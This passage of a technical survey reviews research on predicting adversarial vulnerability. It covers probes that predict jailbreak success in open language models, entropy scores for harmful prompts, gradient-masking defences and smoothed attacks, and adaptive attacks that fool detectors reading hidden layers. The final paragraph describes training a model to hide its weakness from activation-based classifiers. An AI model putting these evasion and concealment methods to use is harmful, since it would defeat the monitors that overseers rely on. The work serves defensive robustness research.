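Real success rates are much lower than 50%, which makes the predictions less useful than the accuracy suggests. On Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the typical method worked on 4% of requests. At that rate, if a probe flags 80% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones, only about one in seven of its flags would be correct.

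The probes did much worse on methods they hadn't been trained on. For each of the ten most successful methods, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on the other methods and tested them on the one left out. The table shows the average accuracy. The MLP probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
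| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

These averages seem to include one test on familiar methods, so the true figures for unseen methods are probably slightly lower. Ministral is the exception, and Kirch and colleagues note that it had no explicit safety training.

They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features. That is plausible, but a badly placed threshold can also cause low accuracy. Each left-out method had 300 attempts, apparently not split evenly between successes and failures. If a method worked 35% of the time and the probe scored every attempt above the threshold for success, the probe's accuracy would be 35% even if it ranked the attempts perfectly. Reporting the AUROC would distinguish between the two explanations.

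The features do seem to affect the models' behaviour. Changing the activations in the direction that the MLP probes associated with success raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, and the opposite change lowered it to 5%. But the probes learn which activations tend to precede a harmful answer, and their training doesn't involve the slope or curvature of the loss, so they don't measure smoothness.

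The main experiments also don't compare the probes with a score taken from the output, such as the probability that the answer begins with a refusal. As with the pseudo-margin for image classifiers, it is therefore unclear how much the hidden activations improve predictions beyond what the output alone allows.

Vulnerability may depend on details of a particular model that no general property of the prompt captures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models of the same kind refuse different prompts when trained separately. Image classifiers, by contrast, largely agreed on which images were hard to defend.

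### Entropy at the middle layers

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used a signal that needs no training. At each position in a prompt, they applied the model's output layer to the activations of a middle layer, which gives a rough prediction of the next token. They then computed the entropy of that prediction:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is low when the prediction is confident and high when it is spread over many tokens. It measures uncertainty about the next token, so it says nothing about how quickly any loss changes when the activations move.

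Their most successful score, monotonicity, is the share of steps along the prompt at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for the model being tested. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen, and up for Gemma. If the entropy goes 5, 4, 4.5, 3, 2, it falls in three of four steps, so the score for Llama would be 0.75.

They tested how well the score separated harmful requests in three standard collections from two sets of ordinary prompts, and then from harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The table gives the average AUROC at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

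| Model | Against ordinary prompts | Against harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The score did worse than guessing on the lookalikes. For Llama, the harmless prompt received the more harmful score in about 65% of pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score responds to how a prompt is constructed, not to whether it is harmful. They note that prompt length affects entropy but did not test length as a baseline, so length could explain part of the original separation. The labels of some lookalikes are debatable, such as a request for an email asking a user for login details, but wrong labels alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

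The advantage of the middle layers is also smaller than the main result suggests. On Llama, monotonicity had an AUROC between 0.926 and 0.947 at every layer tested from 12% to 81% of the model's depth. At the last layer, average entropy reached 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, almost as good as monotonicity at the middle layer. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier trained on hidden activations could already separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts in the early layers.

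None of these entropy results show whether a jailbreak works, because Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether the models answered the harmful requests. The Llama and Gemma versions they used also had no safety training.

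## Do the predictions hold for new models, new attacks and an attacker who knows the measure?

The predictions often don't hold. Measures that rank networks well in one setting can fail completely in another, and weak attacks can make a poor measure look accurate. Detectors based on hidden layers have failed most clearly, because an attacker who knows about the detector can usually fool both it and the classifier. Most of this evidence concerns related measures rather than the smoothness of the loss at a hidden layer.

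### Judging a measure by its worst setting

A measure can predict well on average and still always be wrong in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore judge each measure by its worst setting in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the depth, width, learning rate and number of training images. They use the term "environment" for a pair of settings that differ in only one choice. With ten random seeds per setting, each environment gives 100 pairs of networks to compare.

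For each pair, the measure $C$ predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap $G$, the difference between its test and training error. The sign-error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta C)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two networks. It is 0 if the measure is always right, 0.5 for guessing and 1 if it is always wrong. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. A measure that is perfect in nine environments and always wrong in a tenth has an average sign-error of 0.1 but a robust sign-error of 1.

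In a test of 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs, every measure was wrong every time in at least one environment. Most correctly predicted the effect of adding training images, but the effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. One measure based on flatness did well when the depth rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five.

A single bad environment is enough for a measure to fail this criterion. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the sign-error that each measure stays below in 90% of environments. They discard environments where the gaps differ by less than the noise between seeds, which leaves only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied the width.

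### Small changes in training

Some measures change enormously when the network's performance barely changes. Zhang and Louis (2025) give examples in *Position*, where they argue that many generalisation measures are fragile. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and computed its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output.

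With SGD with momentum, a common optimiser, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. Switching to Adam, another optimiser, at the same learning rate lowered the norm to around 0.1 and removed the steady trend. Dividing Adam's learning rate by ten raised it back to at least 100,000, and the test error hardly changed.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. It fell gradually with SGD but rose about a hundredfold with Adam. Zhang and Louis suspect that Adam keeps enlarging the logits, which would also make the loss look flatter around confident inputs without making them harder to attack.

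A measure can also change too little between datasets. One that many researchers consider among the most reliable gave nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that tracks the difficulty of the data, but it doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it can't reflect differences between training methods.

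Both papers concern ordinary generalisation, so their results for particular measures don't carry over to adversarial vulnerability. Their testing method still applies, and it also works for scores given to individual inputs if each network is treated as an environment. On the 19 CIFAR-10 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the logit margin's average AUROC was above 0.9, but its worst was 0.67. An average can hide such failures, and pooling the networks wouldn't reliably reveal them either, because a pattern in pooled data can differ from the pattern within each network (Simpson's paradox).

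A small test can easily miss the exceptions. Walter and colleagues tested relative sharpness on four architectures. The logit margin failed on two of the 19 networks, and a random sample of four would miss both 61% of the time. The type of input also matters. The entropy score for language models did worse than guessing on harmless lookalike prompts.

### When the attack changes

On ordinary networks, different attacks produce largely similar rankings of how easy images are to flip. Raina and Gales's FGSM ranking closely matched the one from PGD and was also similar to rankings from three attacks that work quite differently. The Spearman correlations were between 0.82 and 0.95.

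Agreement over all images doesn't guarantee agreement about the most robust ones. Raina and Gales's detector identifies images that are robust on all four networks. When they defined robustness with PGD instead of FGSM, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.57 to 0.23 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.25 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Some of the drop may come from the new thresholds, which changed how many images counted as robust.

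Robustness also depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares ten models from RobustBench under several norms. On average, robust accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower than under $\ell_\infty$ alone. Models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the total change over all pixels. A score that correctly identifies inputs safe from $\ell_\infty$ attacks could therefore be wrong about many of them under another norm.

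### Labels from attacks that failed

Researchers label an input robust when their attack fails, so weaknesses in the attack cause errors in the labels. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) show how large these errors can be. They studied six defences that make the loss rugged as a function of the input, a form of gradient masking. Four add random noise inside the network, and two create sudden jumps without randomness.

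On such a surface, the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the direction in which the loss rises overall. Eustratiadis and colleagues attack a blurred version of the loss instead:

$$\tilde{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(x+\eta)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. At each step of PGD, they average the gradients at several random points near the current image, which cancels many of the small bumps. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

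| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-adversaries | 63.2% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Researchers often check an attack by giving it more steps. For weight-covariance alignment, that check would have been misleading, because 90 extra steps lowered robust accuracy by only 3.1 points, whereas smoothing lowered it by another 21 points. At least 35.8% of the images that ordinary PGD would have labelled robust were vulnerable, and the smoothed attack may have missed others.

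Attacks that avoid gradients can still miss adversarial examples. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs, and smoothing lowered robust accuracy under that attack by a further 6 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Averaging over random noise had a similar effect on the defence built on middle layers.

Incorrect labels make a measure look more accurate than it is when the measure fails on the same inputs as the attack. Suppose we test a network on 100 inputs, score each by its gradient norm, and treat a high score as a sign of vulnerability.

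| Inputs | Score | PGD result | True status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | high | flipped | vulnerable |
| 20 | medium | not flipped | robust |
| 40, with masked gradients | low | not flipped | vulnerable |

The score has a perfect AUROC of 1 when measured against the PGD results. Against the true status, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because it ranks half of the vulnerable inputs below all the robust ones.

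This is a particular risk for hidden-layer smoothness. When the hidden gradient vanishes, the input gradient that PGD follows vanishes too, so the measure and the attack fail in the same cases. Attack failures that are unrelated to the score instead pull the AUROC towards 0.5, making a good measure look worse. Repeating the evaluation with stronger attacks of different kinds would help show which is happening.

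### Detectors that read hidden layers

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used such attacks to test ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knows its design but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. The fully informed attacker defeated all ten, although some detectors required larger perturbations on simple images.

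Several of these detectors use hidden layers as input. One, a small network attached to the early layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, the best version caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of clean images. An attacker who knew about the detector evaded it completely. The perturbations had to be 34% larger on average, but people still couldn't see them.

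Another detector flagged images whose features at the last hidden layer were unusual for their predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples had features that were more typical than those of the original image, even though the attacker hadn't tried to make them so. The detector worked better on MNIST, where an attacker needed a perturbation nearly twice as long to evade it, and the perturbation began to be visible. The attacker didn't need to know the exact detector, because they could practise on a copy trained on different data.

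Recent detectors have repeated this pattern. Yun and colleagues built one that tries to reconstruct the middle layers' activations from the last hidden layer and also checks how much the output changes under slight transformations of the image. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack, which didn't take the detector into account. They then used an attack with a budget of 8/255 that also lowered the detector's score. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, this attack failed on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, either because the label didn't change or because the detector caught the attack.

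Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised this share to about 93%. This is promising, but Yun and colleagues say stronger attacks on the detector remain to be tried. They also ran an attack that doesn't use gradients, and about 98% of images were safe from it. But that attack targeted only the classifier, so it doesn't show whether gradient masking protects the detector.

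In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked each of several detectors directly, again at 8/255. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted as clean when its threshold was set to reject about 5% of clean images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on late-layer activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Distance from the typical features | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
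| Network's confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Verifier trained on adaptive attacks | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The verifier is a second network that checks how plausible the first network's answer is. Training the verifier on attacks aimed at it made it much harder to fool, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. It hadn't trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, and it missed about 95% of them on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

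Hidden layers contributed little to the verifier's success. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used patterns in the activations to make some training attacks resemble clean images internally. Leaving these patterns out lowered the share of missed attacks on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, but also made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) found that an attacker can control hidden features without changing the label. Borji made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 images without changing the network's correct answer. A detector based on feature distance flagged them all. When the attack also kept the features close to those of clean images, the detector flagged none, and the network still gave the original label at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted on separate data, failed in the same way.

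### Why scoring clean inputs is different

A detector judges an input the attacker has already modified, so the attacker can adjust that input until the detector accepts it. Knowing how a vulnerability score works doesn't let the attacker change the score of a clean input, so adaptive attacks on detectors aren't direct evidence against such scores.

This protection disappears if the attacker supplies the input. Suppose an online service scores every uploaded photograph and skips further checks for those that look safe. An attacker can upload a finished adversarial example, so the service is in effect using the score as a detector. Relative sharpness would suit this service poorly, because PGD examples often end up in flat regions even when the attacker isn't trying to fool the measure.

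An attacker can also exploit the score without first modifying an input, by choosing which inputs to attack. A filter that catches 95% of vulnerable inputs misses 50 of every 1,000. An attacker who can compute the score can look through a large collection of ordinary photographs for vulnerable ones that the filter misses and attack only those, so the filter's average error rate understates the risk.

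The measure can also fail if someone trains the network to score well on it. A developer who trains a network to have small hidden gradients might get a more robust network, or just one with larger logits and the same vulnerable inputs. Someone could also deliberately train a model this way to hide its vulnerability before releasing it. The "dissociated" chatbots that Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues built show that training can hide a weakness from a classifier that reads a model's unperturbed activations.
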